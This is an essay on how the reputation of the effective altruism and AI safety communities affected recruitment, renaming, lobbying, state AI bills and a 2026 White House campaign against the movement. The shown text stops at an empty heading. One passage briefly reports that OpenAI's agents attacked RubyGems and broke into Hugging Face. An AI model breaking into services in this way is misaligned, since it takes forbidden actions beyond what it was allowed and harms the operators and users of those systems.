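Nobody appears to have asked machine-learning researchers or congressional staff whether they stayed out of AI safety because of these communities' reputation. In 2023 a reader of the post on FTX and public opinion asked whether anyone planned to survey researchers, academics and Bay Area technology workers, and guessed that their opinion of the movement might be much worse than the public's. The author knew of no such plans. The guess is plausible because these groups have heard the gossip about the movement.

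Testimony suggests that some people avoid the label but still do the work. One forum user liked many of the movement's ideas but refused to identify as an effective altruist because it seemed cultish, then felt partly reassured after going to a conference. Similarly, Shazeda Ahmed observed that forum users told one another not to mention a project's link to the movement.

Application numbers show no sign of a general boycott. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) reports that applications to MATS, which Kidd helps run, were growing by 70 per cent a year, and that BlueDot Impact's were growing 4.7-fold. The AI boom and the money on offer would probably have increased applications whatever people thought of the Berkeley community, and a better reputation might have increased them faster.

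Growth in applications to MATS may have stalled in 2026. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows, which implies about 2,280 applicants at an acceptance rate of 4.3 per cent. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 for summer 2026, whereas growth of 70 per cent would have brought nearly 3,900. The programme has since moved to three cohorts a year, so some people may have waited for the next one, and MATS may have counted duplicate or unfinished applications differently in the two years. All these people applied well before the White House attacked effective altruism in September, so the figures don't reflect any effect of that attack.

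MATS made 126 offers in summer 2026, or one for every 17 or 18 applicants. Its policy and strategy track had 445 applicants, 17 of whom received offers. Even if a bad reputation turned away half the applicants, MATS could still fill every place. The field would lose particular people, such as experienced Senate aides or tenured professors, who have reputations to protect and would not apply to a fellowship for beginners anyway.

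Those who still apply may be less devoted than earlier applicants. In an online argument about MATS, a critic claimed that half its fellows could not say why AI might threaten human existence. The programme's representative called this incorrect but agreed that most mentors now look mainly for skill in running experiments, and that reading groups on AI strategy had drawn little interest. Good pay helps offset the stigma for people who care only moderately about the cause. Kidd collected figures from tax filings and found that AI safety and effective altruist employees were "highly compensated", most commonly at about $178,000 in 2023, though the filings leave out many people who earn less than $100,000.

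Iannaccone's model therefore describes the Berkeley core better than the field as a whole. AI safety is recruiting more people with weaker ties to the original communities. Sociologists have long observed a similar change in sects, which tend to become more like ordinary churches as their members prosper. Some longtime members of the field complain that people finish BlueDot's course without seeming aware that anyone fears human extinction, because its summary of the risks begins with discrimination, copyright and privacy.

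### New names

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it said the main reason was its growing work with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. The old name had never included the words "effective altruism", so the change did not remove that label. But journalists had written for two years about Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington, and readers who see "Coefficient" in a new article may not connect it with that earlier coverage.

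Others have moved further from their origins. MATS began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and taught "alignment theory scholars", but its initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. After comparing many causes for more than a decade, 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AI. Some local effective altruist groups have taken neutral names or become AI safety or "AI security" groups, and many individuals now say only that they work on AI safety. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile essay, says scandal led many effective altruists "to renounce the name".

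On a charitable reading, the new names are more accurate. A physicist who joined a testing laboratory in 2025 and has never read Peter Singer can decline to be called an effective altruist without hiding anything. People also change their minds, and the collapse of FTX gave them a good reason to. On a suspicious reading, the same people with the same money have found a name that is not yet linked to fraud in search results, much as Philip Morris renamed itself Altria in 2003 and went on selling cigarettes.

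An outsider can tell these apart, to some extent, by checking whether anything changed besides the name and whether the organisation admits its history. Coefficient does well on the second test because it announced the new name publicly and says what it used to be called. It does less well on the first because most of its money still comes from one couple's fortune. A student group that stops mentioning effective altruism but keeps its reading list and its funder does badly on both, and somewhat resembles the recruiters who would not say which church was giving the dinner.

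The best-known disavowal came from Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who told *WIRED* in March 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology of effective altruism and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) mentions her brother Dario, who took the Giving What We Can pledge as a student, as an example of the movement's long-standing supporters. Torres counts Dario "among the very first EAs" and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

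Daniela Amodei's statement may be true, because someone can donate on a movement's advice and marry one of its leaders without using its name for themselves. Anthropic is also a large company, and most of its staff presumably joined to build AI. But she left out facts that any reporter could find, and effective altruists criticised the statement on their own forum as less than candid.

A denial alone tells listeners very little, since people with no ties to a movement and people with ties to hide would both deny belonging to it. But if listeners then find ties that the denial left out, they have a reason to doubt the speaker's honesty, which the ties alone would not have given them. Attacks on a scientist's honesty do much more damage than attacks on competence, so an evasive answer about effective altruism could hurt a company or a researcher more than admitting the connection would. The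 speaker could easily have given a fuller answer, such as "I was close to it, my husband helped to start it, and here is where I disagree."

Peter Singer, whose essay on famine inspired the movement, has defended the name rather than drop it. In October 2026, after the Trump administration had attacked the movement, he cited *The Economist* in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) as evidence that most people familiar with effective altruism's tenets support it. Rethink Priorities' surveys agree, but only one or two per cent of Americans are familiar with those tenets, and the rest may now be hearing of the movement for the first time from its opponents.

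Some AI safety advocates now campaign against effective altruism instead of only distancing themselves from it. Williams accuses the movement of being too open to handing the future to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has argued in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy machines. These are real ethical disagreements, but they are also useful to an organisation that once took Open Philanthropy's money and now wants conservative allies. Such attacks can backfire, because readers who learn from them that effective altruism is dangerous may also learn how much of AI safety came out of it.

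### Unions, populists and priests

Allies with no connection to Berkeley can do more than a new name to show that concern about AI extends beyond one community. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported an AI safety bill in California in 2024. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Some of these allies are hostile to transhumanism, one of the movements from which AI safety grew. Bannon's programme, *War Room*, employs an editor to warn its audience about transhumanism.

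None of these people is an expert on AI, so their signatures add little to the evidence that AI is dangerous. But the signatures do show that someone can hold that view without having rationalist friends, sharing the rationalists' funder or hoping for immortality. They also lower what sociologists call tension, because a view shared by a friar, a trade unionist and a nationalist broadcaster no longer sets the people who hold it apart from the rest of society.

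The alliance with left-wing populists shows that such support can push AI safety's concerns down the agenda. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and protect electricity bills. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls AI safety "a very junior partner" in this coalition. Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" about deepfakes, immigration enforcement and the price of power. Environmental groups and unions have far more members than AI safety does, so their demands will usually come first when they conflict with those of AI safety.

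Populists have their own suspicions about insiders. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. This complaint is about money and jobs, so changing a name does not answer it. Transformer also reports that several child-safety groups left a coalition on children and AI after realising that OpenAI was funding it. Advocates who hide a connection to Coefficient or Anthropic from a union or a church risk losing that ally in the same way.

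Religious allies may be the hardest to keep, because some people in AI safety do have religious ambitions. David Dalrymple, who led a British government research programme on safe AI, left in spring 2026. He said his next project could reasonably be described as "starting a religion for digital minds", which he thought inappropriate for someone in public office. His openness was admirable, but the plan might trouble religious allies, such as a friar who had just signed a petition alongside Dalrymple's colleagues.

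## Reception by legislatures and agencies

Legislators rarely say they voted against a bill because they distrusted its supporters, so it is hard to tell how a community's reputation affects policy. An early case is nanotechnology, whose most famous advocate moved in the same Californian circles as the first organised transhumanists.

### Drexler and the nanotechnology act of 2003

Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined molecular assemblers, tiny devices that would build almost anything by guiding reactive molecules into position. In Baum's summary (*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, 2003), assemblers would bring something close to immortality and let people settle the solar system. Drexler also warned that self-replicating assemblers and thinking machines threatened life on Earth, and he co-founded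 the Foresight Institute to prepare society for them. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, Al Gore welcomed these ideas as chairman of a congressional subcommittee, days before he became Bill Clinton's running mate, but some people thought Drexler crazy when they first heard them.

Drexler's chief scientific opponent was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need more "fingers" than could fit around a chemical reaction, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that his machines would bring whole molecules together on something like a miniature assembly line. Smalley answered that molecules pushed together usually react in the wrong way. Enzymes can control a reaction precisely, but the known ones need water, so they cannot make steel or silicon crystals.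 Neither man could point to a decisive experiment. According to Baum, Smalley also feared that talk of nanotechnology's dangers would reduce public support for the field.

Congress was meanwhile writing a law to fund nanotechnology. In April 2003, Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, described pollution-free molecular manufacturing to the House Science Committee at a hearing where Ray Kurzweil also testified. On 1 May the committee adopted, by voice vote, an amendment by Representative David Wu that ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the study was to estimate when commercial production might begin and recommend a research agenda (House Committee on Science, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, 2003). The full House passed the bill 405 to 19 (NIH, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*).

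The final law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. Chemists already knew this was possible, since molecules in cooling water arrange themselves into ice this way. Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image* (2004) explains how the change probably came about. Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, said its leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the House's study was a problem. The leaders wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with a market within about 15 years. Tinker asked what anyone would learn from spending $5 million on a feasibility study.

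Mark Modzelewski, president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, told *US News* that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler’s futuristic sci-fi notions", according to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. The New Atlantis, which sympathised with Drexler, reported that Modzelewski compared a law professor on Drexler's side to a drunk who thinks bugs are crawling under his skin. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) warned that without a proper study, molecular manufacturing might take society by surprise.

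The recorded insults date from after Congress had changed the text, which weakens the conclusion of Drexler's supporters that ridicule had beaten science. Tinker says the group's argument to McCain's staff was about return on investment. Congress also kept much that sounded like science fiction. The same law orders a study of safeguards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, brings it forward by several years, and tells the national programme to consider "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Legislators embarrassed by Drexler would be unlikely to have kept these provisions. They dropped the one study that might have given his approach a claim on federal money that companies with nearer-term products also wanted. His poor standing among chemists presumably made the study easier to drop, though McCain's staff left no public account of their reasons.

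The change also mattered less than either side expected, because the scientists who carried out the study examined the broader question anyway. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found molecular manufacturing hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. Its committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding for experiments. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, a fairly generous comparison for work outside mainstream science.

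AI safety's funders knew about this precedent. In a study for Open Philanthropy of how young fields grow, Muehlhauser (2017) titled the section on molecular nanotechnology and cryonics "Failure modes".

### Horizon's fellows in Congress

By 2023 Open Philanthropy had put far more money into Washington than Foresight ever had. In October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had a Horizon fellow. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of defence, homeland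 security and state, and for two congressional committees that would help write AI rules.

Politico also documented grants to the think tanks that Congress consults. Open Philanthropy had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million since 2019, nearly all the center's funding, and had given the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that spring. In April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed several contacts a proposal for licensing advanced AI and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND explained that the document was not final.

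These arrangements were legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay fellows' salaries, but critics objected that they created a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder wants a particular policy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure and compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a supposedly independent foundation.

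Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, did not choose the offices where fellows worked, and did not select people for their beliefs about long-term risk. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that they need not hold any particular worldview. The document therefore does not show a test of belief, though applicants could easily guess what the funder cared about. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Both organisations pointed out that other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

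Critics suspected that Open Philanthropy favoured licensing to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Its spokesman Mike Levine replied that the rules would burden mainly the richest companies, a claim several experts disputed. The theory fits OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for licensing. It fits Anthropic less well, since its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, saying it "looks like picking winners".

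Politico established that Open Philanthropy had bought a great deal of access and that some of it was hard for outsiders to see. It did not identify any clause in a bill that was there because of a fellow. Its evidence that fellows were drafting legislation was a job description on Open Philanthropy's website and photographs of at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum. One of the three senators' offices said its fellow had little to do with AI.

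### The "cult" in Washington

A second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, appeared a couple of months later and focused on culture. It said some observers thought effective altruism had become a cult obsessed with an AI doomsday. It quotes one person using the word, Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University. She said members gave themselves away by using three initials, as Sam Bankman-Fried did, but several American presidents have also been known by three initials. Others mentioned polyamory and a group house in north-west Washington.

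Connell, who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made a more serious allegation. She said her superiors there pressed researchers to describe problems as catastrophic to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre denied that its work was directed at existential threats and said its concern with large biological dangers long predated the first grant. Several other critics would speak only anonymously because they feared losing funding. Their fear is some evidence of the funder's power, even if their complaints were wrong.

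The legislators Politico interviewed gave other reasons for doubt. Senator Cory Booker was concerned about existential risk but more troubled by the AI already sorting job applications and by how unrepresentative the technology industry is. Representative Valerie Foushee called the extreme risks distractions that came from "the world of science fiction". Representative Ted Lieu wondered why the same advocates never asked him to regulate biased facial recognition, though he said, "I believe that they believe what they're saying." Other legislators were persuaded. Senator Mitt Romney called himself more terrified than hopeful about AI, and Senator Mike Rounds said that biological war kept him awake.

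Robin Hanson, an economist who once blogged alongside Yudkowsky, had heard that effective altruists were struggling in Washington because people found them arrogant and they asked for huge changes instead of modest ones. An anonymous researcher said that frightening hyperbole works for two meetings, after which a policymaker needs something to do. Both explanations are about bad lobbying, which advocates can correct without changing their living arrangements.

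The network had some success despite the publicity. RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which was issued two weeks after the first article. The order required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. The licensing plan from Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley never became law. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a roadmap in which it recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and did not propose licensing. But Congress passed hardly any technology legislation in those years, regardless of who supported it.

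One criticism, that the field is insular, did reach an official document. In December 2023 the leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up America's AI safety institute. They had heard that NIST planned to fund outside research and that RAND was a likely recipient. They complained that findings in AI safety were often "self-referential" and had not benefited from experts' criticism. NIST could act on this complaint by opening its grants to competition and review.

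### Sunak's taskforce and Christiano's appointment

In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government took up AI safety faster than Congress did. In June 2023 it chose Ian Hogarth to lead a £100 million taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had recently written in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". That September, Politico's European edition described how Silicon Valley "doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans, and listed advisers and staff with ties to effective altruism. The American article from October said that researchers affiliated with the movement largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI.

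Such ties existed, but few scientists then worked on these dangers without links to the movement's funders, so a government seeking expertise could hardly avoid such ties. Sunak had also heard the same warnings from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who met him in May. He held his summit at Bletchley Park in November, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned potentially catastrophic harm. More than 100 organisations, including trade unions, complained beforehand that the summit marginalised the people AI already affected. In a speech in London that week, Kamala Harris said that an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat.

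Sunak proposed no binding law and said Britain would not rush to regulate. The Labour government that replaced his kept the safety institute, but in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, had already stopped using the word "safety" because he thought effective altruism had tainted it. Ministers had a more obvious reason to drop the word, since they were courting an American administration whose vice president had just told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

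In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at NIST were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute. Its anonymous sources said the staff feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity, and that some resented what they saw as a rushed appointment from above. Christiano had also run an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded. In April the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named him head of AI safety anyway, and no wave of resignations followed.

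Staff at a measurement agency could reasonably ask whether a man who had publicly estimated the chance of an AI takeover would test models impartially. Agencies have rules on conflicts of interest and prior commitments to deal with that question. His membership of a movement is a poor guide to the answer, particularly since he had published a long list of disagreements with the movement's most alarming writer.

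### Three state bills

State legislatures offer a better test than Congress because they voted on several AI safety bills with overlapping supporters.

| Bill | Main backers | What developers of the largest models would have to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Senator Scott Wiener; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security Action California | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, pay for yearly outside audits | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
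| SB 53, California | Wiener; Encode, Economic Security Action California, Secure AI Project | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes; supporters included Encode | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, after the governor narrowed it |

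Opponents of SB 1047 called its supporters doomers and cultists on social media, but mostly used other arguments when they wrote to officials. OpenAI wrote that the federal government should regulate the models it covered and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Investors and start-ups feared for open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, because a developer cannot shut down other people's copies. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked the governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto the bill. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had complained that it was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and neglected discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

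Newsom's veto message does not mention effective altruism or anyone's beliefs about the end of the world. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security", and that it did not take into account whether a system was being used for anything risky. He also accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message is weak evidence of what he thought of the sponsors, because a governor would not call them a cult in a formal document. But the legislature had passed the bill by large majorities, after months in which members could have heard the rumours about its supporters.

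In the most effective personal attack, critics said that Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, would profit from the audits that the bill required. He held a stake in Gray Swan, a start-up that sold AI safety testing. Hendrycks gave up the stake, which addressed the charge but also confirmed that it deserved a response.

SB 53 is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison with SB 1047. The two bills had the same author, went to the same governor and shared two sponsors. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the political arm of the Center for AI Safety as a sponsor. This did not remove the bill's ties to effective altruism, because the project's co-founder Nick Beckstead had run the FTX foundation's main grant programme until the exchange collapsed. SB 53 still became law, which suggests that such ties are not enough to defeat a bill in Sacramento.

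SB 1047 and SB 53 differed much more in the duties they imposed than in who backed them. SB 53 left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the broad duty of care, and mostly required companies to publish and follow plans that the leading ones already had. It followed recommendations from experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed that bill. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support but endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI fought SB 53 much less hard. A year of progress in AI may also have made the danger more believable.

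New York followed the same pattern. In June 2025, the legislature easily passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Industry groups lobbied against it for six months, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million. She signed it shortly after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, so the bill's supporters had enough credibility to get it enacted despite pressure from the White House.

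Opponents of SB 53 also questioned its supporters' motives. In October 2025, after Newsom had signed the bill, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, revealed that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company was in litigation with Elon Musk and wanted to know whether he was secretly funding its critics. It also asked for Encode's communications about the bill. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode.

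### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, brought the charge about motives into national politics. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture its regulators. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reports that the following month he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz.

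Weiss-Blatt's map supports part of the charge, because a few donors pay for most of this work. But the $1 billion covers research on the danger as well as campaigning. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told *Fortune* that the organisations on the map were more fragmented than Sacks suggested. Asked about the comparison with a religion, he joked that a cult that saved 50,000 lives a year "would be some cult". He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which the billionaires seldom mention.

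Sacks's main evidence was a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI did more good than harm, against 39 per cent of Americans. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks himself told the World Economic Forum in January that optimism was lower across Western countries. In the same survey, the Dutch were slightly more pessimistic than the Americans and the Canadians about the same, and a network that spends most of its money in the United States is unlikely to have caused pessimism in the Netherlands.

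The phrase also came too late to explain the administration's policy. Trump had cancelled Biden's order on his first day in office and published a plan for deregulation in July 2025. That month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although Sacks supported the ban. Its opponents included Republican governors and child-safety campaigners, who could not plausibly be called effective altruists. At the forum in January, Sacks complained of a "fit of pessimism" and of 1,200 state AI laws, and his example was Bernie Sanders's call to stop building data centres. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had also asked for limits on them.

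"Doomer Industrial Complex" is a cleverer label than "cult". It is about paid influence rather than odd beliefs, a charge that damages credibility more and that journalists had partly documented. Opponents can also easily make the same accusation in return. In spring 2026, Transformer reported that a group with Sacks's blessing planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in that year's elections.

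### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for Congress in Manhattan. In November 2025 he became the first announced target of Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee's leaders called his bill ideological and said a patchwork of state laws would slow American progress. Bores replied that he was happy to forward the threat to his constituents.

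The advertisements that followed mostly attacked Bores over immigration. He had worked for Palantir, a data analysis company, and the committee told Democratic voters that he had made money from technology used to deport people. He said he had left in 2019 because of the company's work for the immigration service. Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's donors, had co-founded Palantir, so the donors are unlikely to have been worried about its contracts. They evidently thought that calling Bores a doomer, or linking him to a cult, would not lose him many votes in Manhattan.

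Bores's allies also caused him difficulty. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation, and that group's network paid for advertisements for him. A Transformer reader wrote that progressives who had liked him when OpenAI's people were spending against him felt neutral once Anthropic's money arrived. One comment is very weak evidence about the electorate, but it fits the complaint by Sanders's adviser that the AI safety community is too cosy with the companies.

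The primary is a poor test of the label's effect because Bores faced several well-known opponents, including a grandson of President Kennedy and an Assembly colleague whom the retiring congressman had endorsed, and voters had plenty to consider besides AI. The campaign against him was probably aimed at least as much at other legislators, who could see that sponsoring a similar bill might draw similar opposition.

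### The European rules

The same communities had some influence on the European Union's AI Act. From 2021, the Future of Life Institute, which had received money from Musk and other technology donors, lobbied for the law to cover general-purpose models as well as particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The final text covers both. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. An accompanying code of practice, which Yoshua Bengio helped to draft, includes loss of human control among the risks companies must consider.

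These provisions nearly disappeared in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves. Mistral, a French AI start-up advised by a former French digital minister, had lobbied hard for this. That same month, American investors were blaming effective altruism for the OpenAI board's behaviour during the company's crisis, but the three governments based their case on competitiveness and innovation, arguing that binding rules would hold back European companies. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules and largely got them. When Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, it complained of legal uncertainty and overreach.

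The "cult" label seems to have played little or no part in the European debate over AI regulation. European officials already required risk assessments before toys, medicines and machinery could be sold, so they could support the same requirement for AI without accepting a theory about superintelligence. The Commission's own civil servants also wrote the draft rules, which gave opponents fewer outside sponsors to attack.

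### The search for a changed vote

No vote in these episodes can be shown to have changed because someone called a bill's supporters a cult. Proof would require a legislator or an aide to say so, or at least two similar bills whose backers had very different reputations. The California case was nearly the reverse, with similar backers and different bills, and the content of the bills explains the outcomes better than the backers' reputations do.

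A reputation as a cult could still do harm before a bill reaches a vote. An aide who has heard about the group house may not return a call, and a member may decline to sponsor a bill, which is then never introduced. Hanson's rumour that effective altruists had trouble getting through to people is weak evidence of this, and the money spent against Bores could have discouraged sponsors even without the cult label.

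Opponents who got a response from officials or advocates had nearly always asked who was paying or who stood to gain. For example, Hendrycks sold his shares, and the House Science Committee's leaders wrote to NIST about how it would award grants. A hostile rumour about a cult can prompt such questions, which advocates can answer with disclosure even though they cannot answer the rumour itself that way.

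## The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration adopted the charge against effective altruism, which until then had come mostly from writers, investors and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. This episode is the most direct test of what such a charge does when a government makes it. But its effects are hard to separate from those of several other events that changed how people thought about AI, because the attack began within days of them.

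### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

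Coxon told reporters that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer gained from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". By then the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Other insiders had given much the same warning before, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) asked why this one spread when theirs had not.

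One likely reason is that colleagues who still had their jobs agreed with him. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote "Jacob is correct here" when he gave his estimate of the risk of extinction, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* lists three more employees of the two companies who spoke up, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. It concludes that Coxon is "in the majority", but four employees are too few to establish that.

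The news that week also made the warning easier to believe. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) lists several newspaper reports. Anthropic said it had halted efforts by scientists that could have produced biological weapons. OpenAI's agents turned out to have attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's share listing "given everything happening with safety", and Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action, and Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence.

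### From the claim to the claimant

The first attacks targeted Coxon's friends and funders. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes a thread by the researcher Parker Thayer, who found that well-known "doomers" had shared Coxon's post in its first minutes, when shares have the most effect on X's algorithm. Thayer argued that these people belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies, since Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have put money into both. He called the post the start of a sophisticated operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, replied that someone had been preparing the "psy op" for a long time.

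Trump joined in on Monday 14 September with a post calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same day he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over".

An official Pentagon account then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accusing the movement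 of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the armed forces. Anthropic had fallen out with the administration earlier in the year, so officials had reasons unrelated to Coxon to dislike the company.

The third stage was about values. On 24 September, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, described a memo circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser who did not work there. The adviser blamed effective altruism for an "AI-doom pipeline" and wrote that the movement put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo counted Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the network's builders, although Anthropic had been distancing itself from the movement. It also mentioned abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, but did not tie any of them directly to Dario Amodei.

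Curi and Caputo write that the memo sought to portray the movement as "cultish", but the word is their own and does not appear in the passages they quote. Officials publicly called effective altruism un-American and dystopian, which is not quite the same as calling it a cult. The episode is therefore evidence about a broader attack on the community's loyalties, of which the cult comparison was one part.

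The attackers also disagreed about who would profit from regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Other sceptics thought Anthropic and OpenAI wanted rules because only rich companies could afford to comply. Thayer's version is the hardest to make sense of, because Anthropic's investors would lose money if Democrats destroyed the AI industry through regulation.

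The memo's list of values is partly defensible, because voters can reasonably ask what AI policy advisers care about. Someone who thinks a chatbot might suffer could want different laws from someone who finds the idea absurd. Advisers' values are therefore a reason to read a proposed law closely, but they have no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face or whether more capable agents would be harder to stop.

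### Goertzel on Coxon

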